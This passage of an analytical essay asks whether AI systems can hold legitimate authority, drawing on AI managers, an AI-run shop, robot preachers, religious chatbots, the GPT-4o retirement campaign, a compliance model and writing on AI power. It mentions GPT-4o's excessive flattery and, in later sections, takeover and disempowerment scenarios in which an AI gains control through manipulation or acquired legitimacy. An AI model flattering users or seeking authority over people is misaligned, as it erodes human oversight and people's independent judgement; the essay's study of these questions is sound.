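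It is more troubling that people may accept a loss more readily under an AI manager. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) compared human managers with an AI that judged work by principles people had defined. The AI gave harsher evaluations, and its workers earned 40 per cent less. The further an evaluation fell below workers' own estimate of their work, the less fair they thought the process, but this link was weaker under the AI than under human managers, so the AI's workers stayed motivated despite the lower pay.

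This resembles losers' consent, and the workers lost real money. They may have assumed that a machine was impartial and that a low score from it must be deserved. They may also have felt less insulted, because a bad evaluation from software does not express anyone's opinion of them. Only the first explanation would make the AI a more legitimate judge. Either way, an employer could use an AI manager to pay people less without facing as much resentment.

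People who imagine a machine as their boss are less tolerant. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) asked workers and managers about AI "clones" that would stand in for individual managers. One manager predicted that workers would "hate it deeply" if an agent constantly commanded them and added annoying tasks. One worker wanted the real manager wherever emotional intelligence mattered. Participants proposed a protected right to human-only meetings because some workers would not feel able to refuse the clone.

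### What European law requires

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated decision, in breach of their rights under EU data protection law. Uber had pointed to staff who reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, deals with this problem in more detail. It covers companies that organise work through digital platforms, and requires the following:

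- A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.
- Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. These people need the training and authority to override a decision, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.
- At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.
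- Workers can demand an explanation of a decision that software made or supported, and a human contact to discuss it with. They can also ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks.

The directive also makes it easier for workers to claim the status of employees. Member states must write these rules into national law by 2 December 2026. A directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so a courier generally cannot sue a platform under it and depends on national law instead. If a government misses the deadline, the European Commission can take it to court, and national judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

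The rule on dismissal still lets software assign deliveries, but it requires that the people who review dismissals have real authority to overrule the software. Without that authority, their review would be nominal, which is the human-washing that Chen and colleagues warned of in courts.

### AI agents as employers

In 2026 some people started working for AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out tasks on their own. RentAHuman, a website launched in February, lets agents hire people for jobs in the physical world. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. Registering takes little effort, so the figure mostly reflects curiosity. People who accept these jobs do so for an agreed price and can turn down the next one.

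Andon Market, a gift shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, is closer to an ordinary workplace. The start-up Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000 and told it to open a profitable shop. Luna chose the stock, advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone or by video call with its camera off. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* reports that some applicants did not know they were talking to an AI.

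Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, called Luna "probably the most lenient boss I have ever had", according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff, and answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". It also posted an employee's salary in a public channel and sent messages late at night. Rivera said she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things, and she did not think an AI boss would work without humans.

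In August Andon Labs disclosed that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes the decision as less independent than the headlines suggested. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it until the lab prompted it to look for its policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and the lab's staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. The lab formally employs everyone at the shop and guarantees their pay. Luna fell short of Weber's official, who applies written rules consistently.

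Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees little purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. That gives staff a reason to cooperate that workers in an ordinary shop lack, since they know they are part of an experiment, as did the people who renamed files in Manitoba. Rivera was also commenting on a boss that hardly ever refused anything. Her view of Luna's right to give orders would be easier to judge if Luna had refused her a day off and she had gone in to work.

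## Robot preachers, religious chatbots and devotion to AI companions

Machines that have issued rulings and orders so far have mostly relied on rules and offices, the basis of Weber's legal-rational authority. His two older types, traditional and charismatic authority, rest on custom and on devotion to an exceptional figure. Religion is a good place to look for both, since clergy hold some of the oldest customary positions and prophets are among the clearest examples of charisma. Devotion to AI has also grown outside religion, most visibly among users of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI withdrew twice.

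### An android in a Kyoto temple

In March 2019 Kodaiji, a 400-year-old Buddhist temple in Kyoto, unveiled a preaching android called Mindar. According to Baffelli's *The Android and the Fax* (2021), the temple developed it with the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University and presents it as a manifestation of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. The Diplomat (2019) put the cost at 100 million yen, about $909,000. Mindar moves its eyes, hands and torso, and gives a 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra, a Buddhist scripture. The sermon is pre-programmed, so Mindar is much simpler than a chatbot.

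Kodaiji Temple presented its new android, Mindar, as something old, much as Weber's traditional chief presents a new rule. According to a pamphlet quoted in *The Metaphysical Can Opener*, Kannon can take many shapes to help those who suffer, and the android is one of them. The temple also describes Mindar as the first image of the Buddha to move and talk, after 2,000 years of statues. Monks chanted, drummed and rang bells at the unveiling, although some senior figures in the temple disapproved of the project. Mindar has a stronger link to tradition than Diella got from its folk costume, because the tradition's custodians vouched for it.

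Baffelli mentions some visitors who cried during the sermon and others who thought a robot should not preach in a temple. Good Morning America's *Robot 'deity' preaches Buddha's scripture in Japanese temple* describes a 62-year-old woman who came every week. But revering Mindar would not necessarily mean obeying it. People bow to statues that give them no instructions, and Mindar may be closer to a statue than to a priest.

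### Three studies of machine preachers

*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) tested how people respond to a robot preacher. For six weeks, the researchers surveyed visitors leaving two neighbouring buildings at Kodaiji temple, one where the robot Mindar preached and one where a human did. They excluded 24 people who had come specially to see Mindar. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about $8, and could donate any part of it to the temple. Visitors also rated both preachers' credibility, for example whether each was a good religious role model and believed the message of the sermon.

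The second study took place at a Taoist temple in Singapore. A robot preached on some days and a human on others, in random order, and both gave the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching*. Visitors received five Singapore dollars and could donate from it. For the third study, the researchers recruited American Christians online and had them all read the same sermon. They told some participants that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. Participants then imagined hearing it at their own place of worship and rated how committed to their faith they would feel.

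| Study | Participants | Credibility of the preacher | Religious commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist temple, Kyoto | 398 | Human 3.51, robot 3.12 (out of 5) | 80% donated after the human, 68% after the robot |
| Taoist temple, Singapore | 239 | Robot 1.15 points lower (out of 5) | Donations roughly a quarter lower after the robot |
| American Christians online | 274 | Human 7.55, AI 4.40 (out of 10) | Human 6.41, AI 5.41 (out of 10) |

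Each study has a weakness. In Kyoto the two preachers gave different sermons, and Mindar's audience was less religious to begin with (39 per cent believed in God, compared with 62 per cent of the human's audience), though the gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for this. In Singapore the researchers randomised whole days within a two-week period, not individual visitors, so a few unusual days could have skewed the result despite the sample of 239. The online participants only imagined their reactions. Since these weaknesses differ and the results agree, the general finding is fairly convincing. The effect is modest, though, because two thirds of the people who heard Mindar still donated.

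Jackson and colleagues explain the result with a theory from cultural evolution research. People learn more readily from someone whose actions would be against his interests if he did not believe what he taught. The standard example is a person who eats a blue mushroom to show that it is safe. Celibacy, fasting and frequent prayer similarly show that clergy believe what they preach. A robot cannot believe anything or feel the loss of giving something up, so its sermon lacks this evidence. In the online study, participants thought the AI had much less of a mind than the preacher, and this belief statistically accounted for its lower credibility. They also found the AI less likable, which was separately associated with lower commitment.

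In Singapore, visitors who heard the robot also rated the temple 0.80 points less credible. The damage spread from the machine to the institution that gave it authority, whereas in Albania a scandal at the IT agency had damaged the standing of the virtual minister. In Kyoto, the robot reduced donations most among people who thought highly of human preachers and had no clear effect among those who thought less of them. A religious body that replaces its clergy with machines may therefore lose the respect of the members who value clergy most.

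The researchers doubt that any redesign could make a robot fully credible while people think it has less of a mind than a human. Participants who saw robots and AI as more human-like found machine preachers more credible, but still less credible than human preachers. The online study predates ChatGPT, and people who have talked to a modern chatbot may be more likely to believe it has a mind.

### Chatbots that speak as Jesus

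Unlike Mindar, a chatbot can answer questions. Mint's *Does an LLM hear your prayers?* describes Text With Jesus, an app that simulates conversations with Jesus and the apostles, and with Satan for premium subscribers. A company called Just Like Me offers video calls with a "Jesus AI". ChurchLeaders' *What If People Treat ‘Jesus AI’ Like the Real Jesus?* found that a subscription cost $39.95 a month and a 24-minute call cost $24.75. Some Christians called it blasphemy. The company's founder, Jeffrey Tinsley, replied that it presents the chatbot as a reflection of Jesus' teachings and "not Jesus himself".

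Some users respond to religious chatbots as though they were more than software. Siraj Raval, a self-described atheist who regularly attends a church in Idaho, told Richter (*From churches to chatbots*, 2026) that the app TalkToHim made him feel heard by a divine presence. He found it better than reading the Bible. When St Peter's Chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put an AI Jesus in its confessional as an art project, some visitors thanked it, and the theologian Marco Schmid was surprised at how seriously people took it.

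A chatbot that speaks as Jesus has borrowed legitimacy, because a believer who follows its advice may think she is obeying Jesus, whose authority she already accepts. But the software also answers questions that scripture never mentions, so a company's product generates what Jesus would supposedly say about her divorce or her debts. The risk of misplaced trust is greater if she does not know that software wrote the answers. *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI* (Anis, 2026) reported on AI-generated religious teachers with audiences in the millions. Someone who mistakes such a figure for a real monk accepts his authority because she thinks he is human, so these audiences are poor evidence that people accept an AI as a teacher.

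Clergy are more comfortable with AI as an assistant than as a religious voice. In a 2024 poll by the research firm Barna, cited by Mint, three quarters of senior Protestant pastors in America agreed that God can work through AI. Two in five saw merit in using it to prepare sermons, but only one in ten were comfortable having it write them. Pope Leo XIV has warned Catholic priests against using AI for sermons. Robert Spitzer, a priest, developed MagisAI, a chatbot that teaches young people about Catholicism, but says he would never call it Jesus. Another priest, Andrew Pinsent, thinks an imitation of Jesus amounts to idolatry.

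Other objections concern how religious authority passes from one person to another. Steven Croft, the bishop of Oxford, told Richter that Christianity is inherently personal because God became a human being in Jesus. The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda told Anis that AI may help with information and insight but cannot transmit spirituality. Both objections leave room for a machine that a religious teacher supervises. Justin Lester, a Baptist pastor in California, has gone furthest with this by creating a digital double of himself. Christianity Daily's *California Pastor Creates 24/7 Digital AI Version of Himself* reports that members of his congregation can ask it for advice at any hour. They presumably trust its answers because they trust him, although he may never see what it tells them.

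### Chatbots as prophets and guides

For Weber, a charismatic leader needs exceptional gifts, followers who recognise those gifts, and continuing proof of them. Little stresses in *Playing with Fire (Again)* that Weber also set charisma against rules and custom, because a charismatic leader overturns them. An AI priest that repeats established doctrine could not be charismatic in this sense, but a chatbot that gives its user a new revelation might be.

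In Rolling Stone's *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* (2025), Miles Klee interviewed people whose partners believed ChatGPT had shown them cosmic truths or chosen them for a mission. One teacher's partner told her he might have to leave her unless she used it too, because it was helping him grow so fast. Klee heard these stories mainly from worried relatives, and some of the people they described may have been mentally ill. Still, a man who is ready to end a relationship over what he has learned from a chatbot is much closer to a follower than an ordinary user is.

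People have also tried to form movements around AI. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church called Way of the Future for the worship of an AI deity, closed it around the end of 2020 and announced a revival in 2023. The church looked forward to a future AI and did not obey an existing one. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, describes users whose chatbots had adopted similar mystical personas and often wrote about spirals. The users published the chatbots' messages for one another, along with prompts for producing similar personas. Readers cannot tell from public posts how many of these users were sincere.

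Nobody has counted the people who treat a chatbot as a spiritual guide. The nearest figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Most people attached to a chatbot probably see it as a friend or partner, so the number who see one as a spiritual guide could be far smaller.

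### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Thousands protested online within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option for paying customers.

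In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with this hashtag from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Several people had named their chatbot. One thought that a persona called Rui would no longer be himself on another model, and another regretted not getting to say goodbye to "Hugh". The posts do not represent ChatGPT's users in general, because they came from only 381 accounts and people who campaign on social media may exaggerate their feelings.

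In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*, OpenAI's announcement, cited as one reason that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how many people preferred it, since most users had no access to it by then, but it also suggests that the campaign represented a small minority. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'*, reported that over 21,000 people had signed a petition to save the model and that one woman had wept over the loss of her AI husband, Barry. OpenAI was also facing wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o. In China, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, organised users wrote to OpenAI's investors. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

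Developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI scheduled the oldest of these for removal on 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date for the rest. 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported that the campaign was still active in October. One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that people could run it themselves.

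### Whether devotion amounts to authority

The campaign meets Weber's conditions only in part. Its members recognised something special in GPT-4o and wanted it to keep proving itself. One tested it in a live video conversation in October 2026 and praised its real-time understanding of people. But they valued it for seeming human, while the followers Weber describes believe their leader has powers ordinary people lack. There is also little sign that they obeyed it. They loved it as a friend or partner, and deep grief for a friend does not show that the friend had a right to give orders.

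Much of the protest was about OpenAI's authority. Lai found that 28 per cent of posts mentioning a loss of choice used the language of rights, against 15 per cent of other posts. Posts about a loss of choice were not clearly more likely to express grief. One user insisted that she had a basic right to choose whom she talked to. These users denied that a company had the right to take the model away without consulting them, and were demanding the kind of hearing Tyler describes.

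Critics of AI charisma can point to how readily chatbots flatter users. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable. A leader makes demands on followers, while a chatbot that adapts to each user mostly gives people what they already want. One user whose post Lai collected complained that GPT-5 was "even daring to make demands", and seems to have preferred GPT-4o partly because it did not behave like an authority. But flattery and leadership can go together. Being told that one has been chosen is flattering, and it can be the first step towards giving up a job or a marriage for a mission. One can tell them apart by looking for cases where a user made a serious sacrifice that she had not wanted to make until the chatbot asked.

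Charismatic leaders also usually have a community of followers, whereas each of GPT-4o's admirers had a private relationship with a different persona, such as Rui, Hugh or Barry. The campaign did bring these users together, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers it a safety problem when attachment leads people to resist a model's retirement. The campaigners shared a grievance against OpenAI and an affection for the same software, but they had no common instructions to follow, unlike the users Lopez described, whose chatbots produced similar teachings.

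The maker's power to switch a model off is a more serious obstacle. OpenAI could also change the relationship without doing so. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT might move an emotional conversation to another model, even if the user had chosen a specific one. Human leaders can also be silenced, and their followers sometimes become more devoted afterwards. Weber thought charisma could outlast a leader if it passed to a successor or became attached to an office. GPT-4o's followers rejected the successor OpenAI offered, and eight months after the model left ChatGPT some were trying to preserve the original. Their devotion had survived the model's removal, but any influence GPT-4o had over their daily decisions depended on their being able to talk to it.

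### Habit over a generation

Traditional authority does not require exceptional gifts, so an AI might acquire it through long use. Children who have always asked a chatbot what to do could grow up thinking of this as the normal way to decide. But a habit becomes a tradition in Weber's sense only if people believe that the old way is binding and reproach those who depart from it. Generations of people set their clocks by radio time signals without feeling that ignoring one would wrong the broadcaster.

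Rapid replacement also makes it hard for any one model to become customary. By Wu's count, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, the longest that any model after the original had lasted. A tradition would more likely form around a lasting role that successive models could fill, such as a family's adviser or a temple's preacher. Kodaiji could replace Mindar's hardware and software many times and still present the robot as Kannon.

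Researchers could look for such a tradition by asking people who grew up with AI whether ignoring its advice is wrong, rather than just unwise. They could also watch how people react when a model is replaced or makes a serious mistake. Followers of a tradition would transfer their loyalty to the next model, or blame a bad model but still accept the role it filled. Neither group described here did so, since GPT-4o's admirers refused to switch and Dietvorst's participants gave up on a model after a few errors.

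To separate the effect of growing up with AI from the effect of being young, researchers would need to survey several generations at the same ages, which would take decades. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and a child born that month will turn 18 in 2040.

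## Whether legitimacy would be a separate source of power for an AI

GPT-4o's admirers loved it but did not obey it, and ride-hailing drivers follow their app largely because it controls their income. If people saw an AI as a rightful authority, it would have a kind of power over them that neither of these systems has. Sceptics can reply that this power would turn out to be just persuasion, coercion or usefulness.

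### A test for the claim

Compliance rests on legitimacy if it continues when the AI gives no reasons and cannot penalize anyone. Suppose a farming district uses an AI to share out river water during a drought, and one evening it tells a farmer not to water her field the next day. If it also sends a forecast that convinces her the river will run dry, it has persuaded her. If it can fine her, she may be obeying out of fear. But if it sends only the order, nobody measures how much water she takes, and she still leaves her pump off, neither persuasion nor fear explains her compliance.

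The farmer may have other reasons to obey. She may assume that the AI has better data than she does and treat its order as evidence, as Logg's participants treated an estimate of a man's weight. She may worry about what her neighbours will think, or want to share the water fairly whoever gives the orders. The test is therefore more convincing if she thinks the order is a mistake, and if other farmers receive the same instruction from a source with no authority, such as an anonymous notice. If more farmers obey the AI than the notice, the difference is a rough measure of its authority.

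The condition about reasons applies to a single order, because an authority that never explained itself would probably soon lose its authority. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that when people cannot tell why a system acted, even its accurate decisions look arbitrary to them. He thinks that stable published principles, short letters of explanation when much is at stake, and a reliable way to get a decision reconsidered could take the place of explaining every output. An AI might have to explain itself often enough that people would trust it when it did not.

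### How much the felt duty adds

A small calculation shows what such an AI would gain. Suppose that the cost of obeying an order varies between farmers and is spread evenly from 0 to 10, so that a tenth of them would lose less than 1, another tenth between 1 and 2, and so on. A farmer complies if her cost is below the expected penalty plus her felt duty to obey, measured in the same units. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that someone catches her. Up to a maximum of 100 per cent,

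share who comply = (chance of detection × penalty + felt duty) ÷ 10

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Felt duty | Share who comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| 10% | 20 | 3 | 50% |
| 25% | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 0% | 20 | 3 | 30% |
| 0% | 20 | 0 | 0% |

With a penalty of 20 and a 10 per cent chance of detection, only the fifth of farmers with the lowest costs comply. If farmers see the authority as legitimate and so feel a duty to comply worth 3, compliance rises to 50 per cent. Without that duty, the district would have to catch 25 per cent of offenders to reach the same level of compliance, and it would spend two and a half times as much on inspections if their cost rises in proportion to the detection rate.

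Legitimacy also lets an authority govern behaviour it cannot observe, which threats alone cannot do. When the chance of detection is zero, no fine has any effect, however large, but 30 per cent of farmers still obey if they feel a duty to.

People who think an order is rightful may also help to enforce it. A farmer who left her own field dry might report a neighbour who watered his, or refuse to sell him seed. If such reports raised the chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent, compliance would rise from 50 to 60 per cent without extra inspectors. This help matters more for an AI than for most human rulers, because software often needs people to carry out its decisions. If clerks, guards and bank staff believed in an AI's right to give orders, it could coerce people who did not.

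Finally, legitimacy could help an AI keep people's support after a single mistake. Dietvorst's model lost much of its support after such mistakes. A farmer who thinks the AI has the right to allocate water can believe that one of its orders was wrong and still follow the next.

The calculation assumes that everyone feels the same sense of duty. If 30 per cent of farmers would obey any order and the rest felt no duty, the average duty would still be 3, but compliance with a 10 per cent chance of detection would be 44 per cent, not 50. A devoted minority gains a ruler less compliance than a mild sense of obligation that everybody shares, because the devoted would comply even without the fines.

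The calculation also treats duty and enforcement as independent, though each can affect the other. Experiments that Engel ran with a colleague suggest that people follow rules if others do, so too little enforcement can make those who comply less willing to continue. Too much enforcement can also weaken people's sense of duty if they find the methods intrusive. Suppose the district puts cameras on every pump, which raises detection to 15 per cent but halves the felt duty to 1.5. Compliance then falls from 50 to 45 per cent.

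### Why automated enforcement makes legitimacy less necessary

AI also makes enforcement cheaper, which reduces the value of legitimacy to anyone who controls the enforcement. Engel points out that once an activity leaves digital traces, checking it costs very little, and a government could even block access to the activity until a person has proved to a language model that they followed the rules. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, gives the example of a car lease that disables the vehicle when the driver misses a payment, until payments resume. He argues that a more certain penalty, like a more severe one, carries more weight in people's decisions. In the calculation, farmers who feel no duty comply fully when the chance of detection is 50 per cent.

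Some systems go further and remove the choice, for example when software blocks a user from copying a film. The user isn't obeying an order, because disobeying isn't possible. A government or company with enough of this technology could rule people even if they thought it had no right to.

Legitimacy would matter most to an AI that had no means of enforcement. A chatbot cannot fine anyone or lock a car, so any authority it had over its users would have to come from their beliefs. Legitimacy would also matter where people can avoid an AI's sensors, and where the AI needs more than compliance from them, such as effort, honest information or a willingness to report others.

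### What the evidence on human authorities supports

All of this assumes that feeling a duty to obey changes what people do. The best-known evidence comes from Tyler, who interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) about everyday offences such as speeding and littering. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler controlled for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their own moral views also mattered, but these are a separate reason to comply, because someone who thinks drunk driving is wrong has a reason to avoid it even if no authority forbids it.

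In a 2017 review of research on procedural justice and compliance, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep doubted that the link was causal. People who rarely break the law may think well of the police because they have few unpleasant encounters with them. Upbringing or neighbourhood might shape both respect for the law and behaviour. Tyler's respondents also reported their own offences, and people who say they respect the law may be less willing to admit to breaking it. To settle the matter, researchers would have to change people's belief in an authority's legitimacy and then observe what they did.

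If Nagin and Telep are right, the 30 points that a felt duty adds in the calculation could be much smaller or even zero, though it is unlikely to be zero for every authority. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, draw on research by the political scientist Margaret Levi to argue that even basic functions of democratic states, such as collecting taxes, depend on widespread voluntary compliance. But people also comply voluntarily for reasons other than legitimacy, including habit, agreement with the purpose of a tax, and a readiness to pay as long as others do.

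The effect of legitimacy on obedience would be easier to study for an AI than for a police force. Researchers cannot randomly decide which citizens grow up trusting the police, but a district could tell randomly chosen farmers, truthfully, that their elected council had voted for the AI water system, and not tell the others. If the informed farmers obeyed the system more often when nobody was watching, the belief that it was authorised would have caused the difference. Studies that only ask people how legitimate an AI seems would not show whether that belief causes obedience, which is the problem Nagin and Telep found in the research on policing.

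### Legitimacy among accounts of AI power

Writers on the dangers of advanced AI have mostly focused on its abilities. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might use to gain control: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Legitimacy is not on the list and would fit poorly there, because it consists of other people's beliefs rather than a skill. An AI skilled at social manipulation might acquire legitimacy that way, much as an economically productive AI could acquire money.

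People can accept a system's rulings even if it is neither intelligent nor persuasive. They accept the random selection of jurors, which involves no intelligence, and baseball uses cameras to settle disputes without trying to persuade the players. An assessment of only an AI's capabilities would miss this kind of influence.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat legitimacy as the basis of a separate kind of power. They distinguish economic power, physical power, two kinds of power over information, and "authoritative" power, which they define as the ability to command on the basis of recognised legitimacy. They think AI's power is currently most obvious in the two kinds that concern information, which are control over what counts as fact and control over how people interpret it. Their examples of AI's authoritative power are delegated decisions and reliance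 on tools such as diagnostic systems. But a doctor can rely on a diagnostic tool without thinking it has any right to command her.

They also argue that people transfer legitimacy to AI when they adopt it for decisions about credit, hiring or medical diagnosis. This conflates the people who adopt a system with the people it makes decisions about. A bank that adopts a credit-scoring system may well defer to it, but an applicant who is turned down did not choose the system. Her acceptance is the better test of legitimacy, and the bank's decision to buy the software is no evidence that she accepts it.

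Lazar describes three ways of having power over someone: affecting her interests, changing her options, and shaping her beliefs and desires. He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear examples of systems that exercise power over their users. A belief in an AI's right to command differs from the other beliefs an AI could shape in the third way. If an AI shapes someone's beliefs about a vaccine, she acts on those beliefs, but if she believes the AI has the right to decide whether she takes it, she may act against everything else she believes about the vaccine.

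Lazar treats legitimacy as a standard for judging power. He asks what power is used for, how it is used and who uses it, and he insists that good results cannot settle the last two questions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Google and Apple designed the system that let phones warn people of contact with an infected person. They chose to protect privacy by keeping the data on people's phones, so health authorities could not use it in their own contact tracing. Lazar argues that even if the companies weighed privacy and health correctly, the choice belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries. Because he is concerned with whether power is justified, he leaves open whether people who used the system thought the companies had a right to design it as they did.

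Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), also writes about normative legitimacy. Algocracy is his term for government in which algorithms limit people's opportunities to take part in public decisions and to understand them. He worries about secrecy, but at least as much about systems that people could not understand even if they saw every detail. Such opacity still seems wrong when officials chose the algorithm, because they owe the public explanations even if the algorithm does not. Danaher's argument also implies a problem with perceived legitimacy. The subjects of an AI that passed the test of obedience without reasons would be content not to understand it, which would remove one of the pressures on a government to keep its decisions understandable.

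Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control without any AI having legitimacy. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs human guards, who can refuse orders. This dependence would weaken if AI supplied the revenue, the security forces and the administration. Elections could continue and politicians could still sign laws, while AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws and advised on which to pass. Citizens would still think they were obeying human governments.

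*Gradual Disempowerment* thus suggests that an AI could become powerful without legitimacy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. But even if progress were slower, AI could gain a good deal of influence through officials who approve its proposals. The more modest claim that legitimacy is a separate source of power means only that an AI with legitimacy could get some people to do things that neither its usefulness nor its hidden influence could.

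### How it differs from persuasion

AI's power to persuade is much better documented than its authority. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped to choose the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

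The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap, and limiting the AI to short messages at about human typing speed closed it. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

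In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to an AI or to a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

These results concern an AI that supplies many reasons quickly, and its advantage disappeared when it could supply fewer. An AI with authority would not need to say much. In the water example, a message that convinced every farmer that a dry day would cost her 3 less than she had thought would raise compliance from 20 to 50 per cent, as a felt duty worth 3 does. But the duty would also cover the next order, about a different field or crop, which would otherwise need a new argument.

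Persuasion also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. People who talk to an AI every day might keep their new opinions for longer than people who had one conversation. Still, an AI that relied on persuasion would have to keep talking to people, while a court can summon someone after years without contact and expect them to appear.

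### Whether borrowed legitimacy counts

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call AI's legitimacy "entirely derivative, borrowed" from the people and institutions that build, use and rely on it. Much of the evidence supports this. Albania's Constitutional Court held that using an AI tool cannot transfer a public power to the tool, and people who obeyed robots in laboratories seem to have been at least partly obeying the researchers. On this view, legitimacy gives power to the sponsor, and the AI only delivers the sponsor's orders.

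The objection that an AI's authority would be borrowed also applies to nearly all officials. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) gives the example of a Magistrate Smith, who is entitled to set someone's bail conditions when another person, Joe, is not. Smith is entitled to do this because of the appointment, not any personal quality. Although this authority is borrowed, Smith can still use it to send people to jail.

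Whether an AI with borrowed legitimacy has power of its own depends on how closely the lender controls it. If the district council checks every water order and changes those it dislikes, the council holds the power. If it checks the system only once a year, farmers will follow orders the council has never considered because they respect the council. Between inspections, the AI decides how that respect is used, so it has power of its own within the limits the council has set.

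The values built into the system then become important. Engel and his colleagues gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person would save five. All four were more willing than human participants to divert a runaway trolley onto one person. Three were also quite willing to push someone off a bridge or let one patient die, but the fourth, Claude, was very hesitant. Instructions to reason differently changed some models' answers far more than others'. A government that lent its authority to one of these systems would also be lending it to moral views that it had not chosen and might not know about. Engel adds that private companies develop all the leading models, so some of the power could pass to them.

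Borrowed authority can also become independent over time. A court that a government founded may eventually be respected enough that people would defend it against a later government. A conflict between an AI and its sponsor would test whether the same had happened to the AI. If the council told farmers to ignore the water system and some kept following it because they thought it had the right to decide, the system's authority would no longer come only from the council. GPT-4o's admirers resisted its owner, but out of affection for the model. Apart from a few users who believe that a chatbot has given them a mission, it is hard to find anyone who obeys an AI against the wishes of the institution behind it.

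### Whether persuasion could produce the belief

Even if obeying a command without being given reasons is different from being persuaded, an AI might have gained that obedience by persuading people of its right to command. Engel describes managing public perceptions as a classic task of government and expects governments to use AI for it, particularly by tailoring messages to individuals. An AI that can out-argue champion debaters about policy could presumably also argue well for its own authority.

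An AI might not need arguments to seem legitimate. Abiri cites a study in China in which the outward forms of legality, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made controversial policies such as online censorship seem more legitimate. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect than these forms did. Abiri warns that legitimacy built on form alone would be fragile in democracies, where people expect to have a say and a chance to object.

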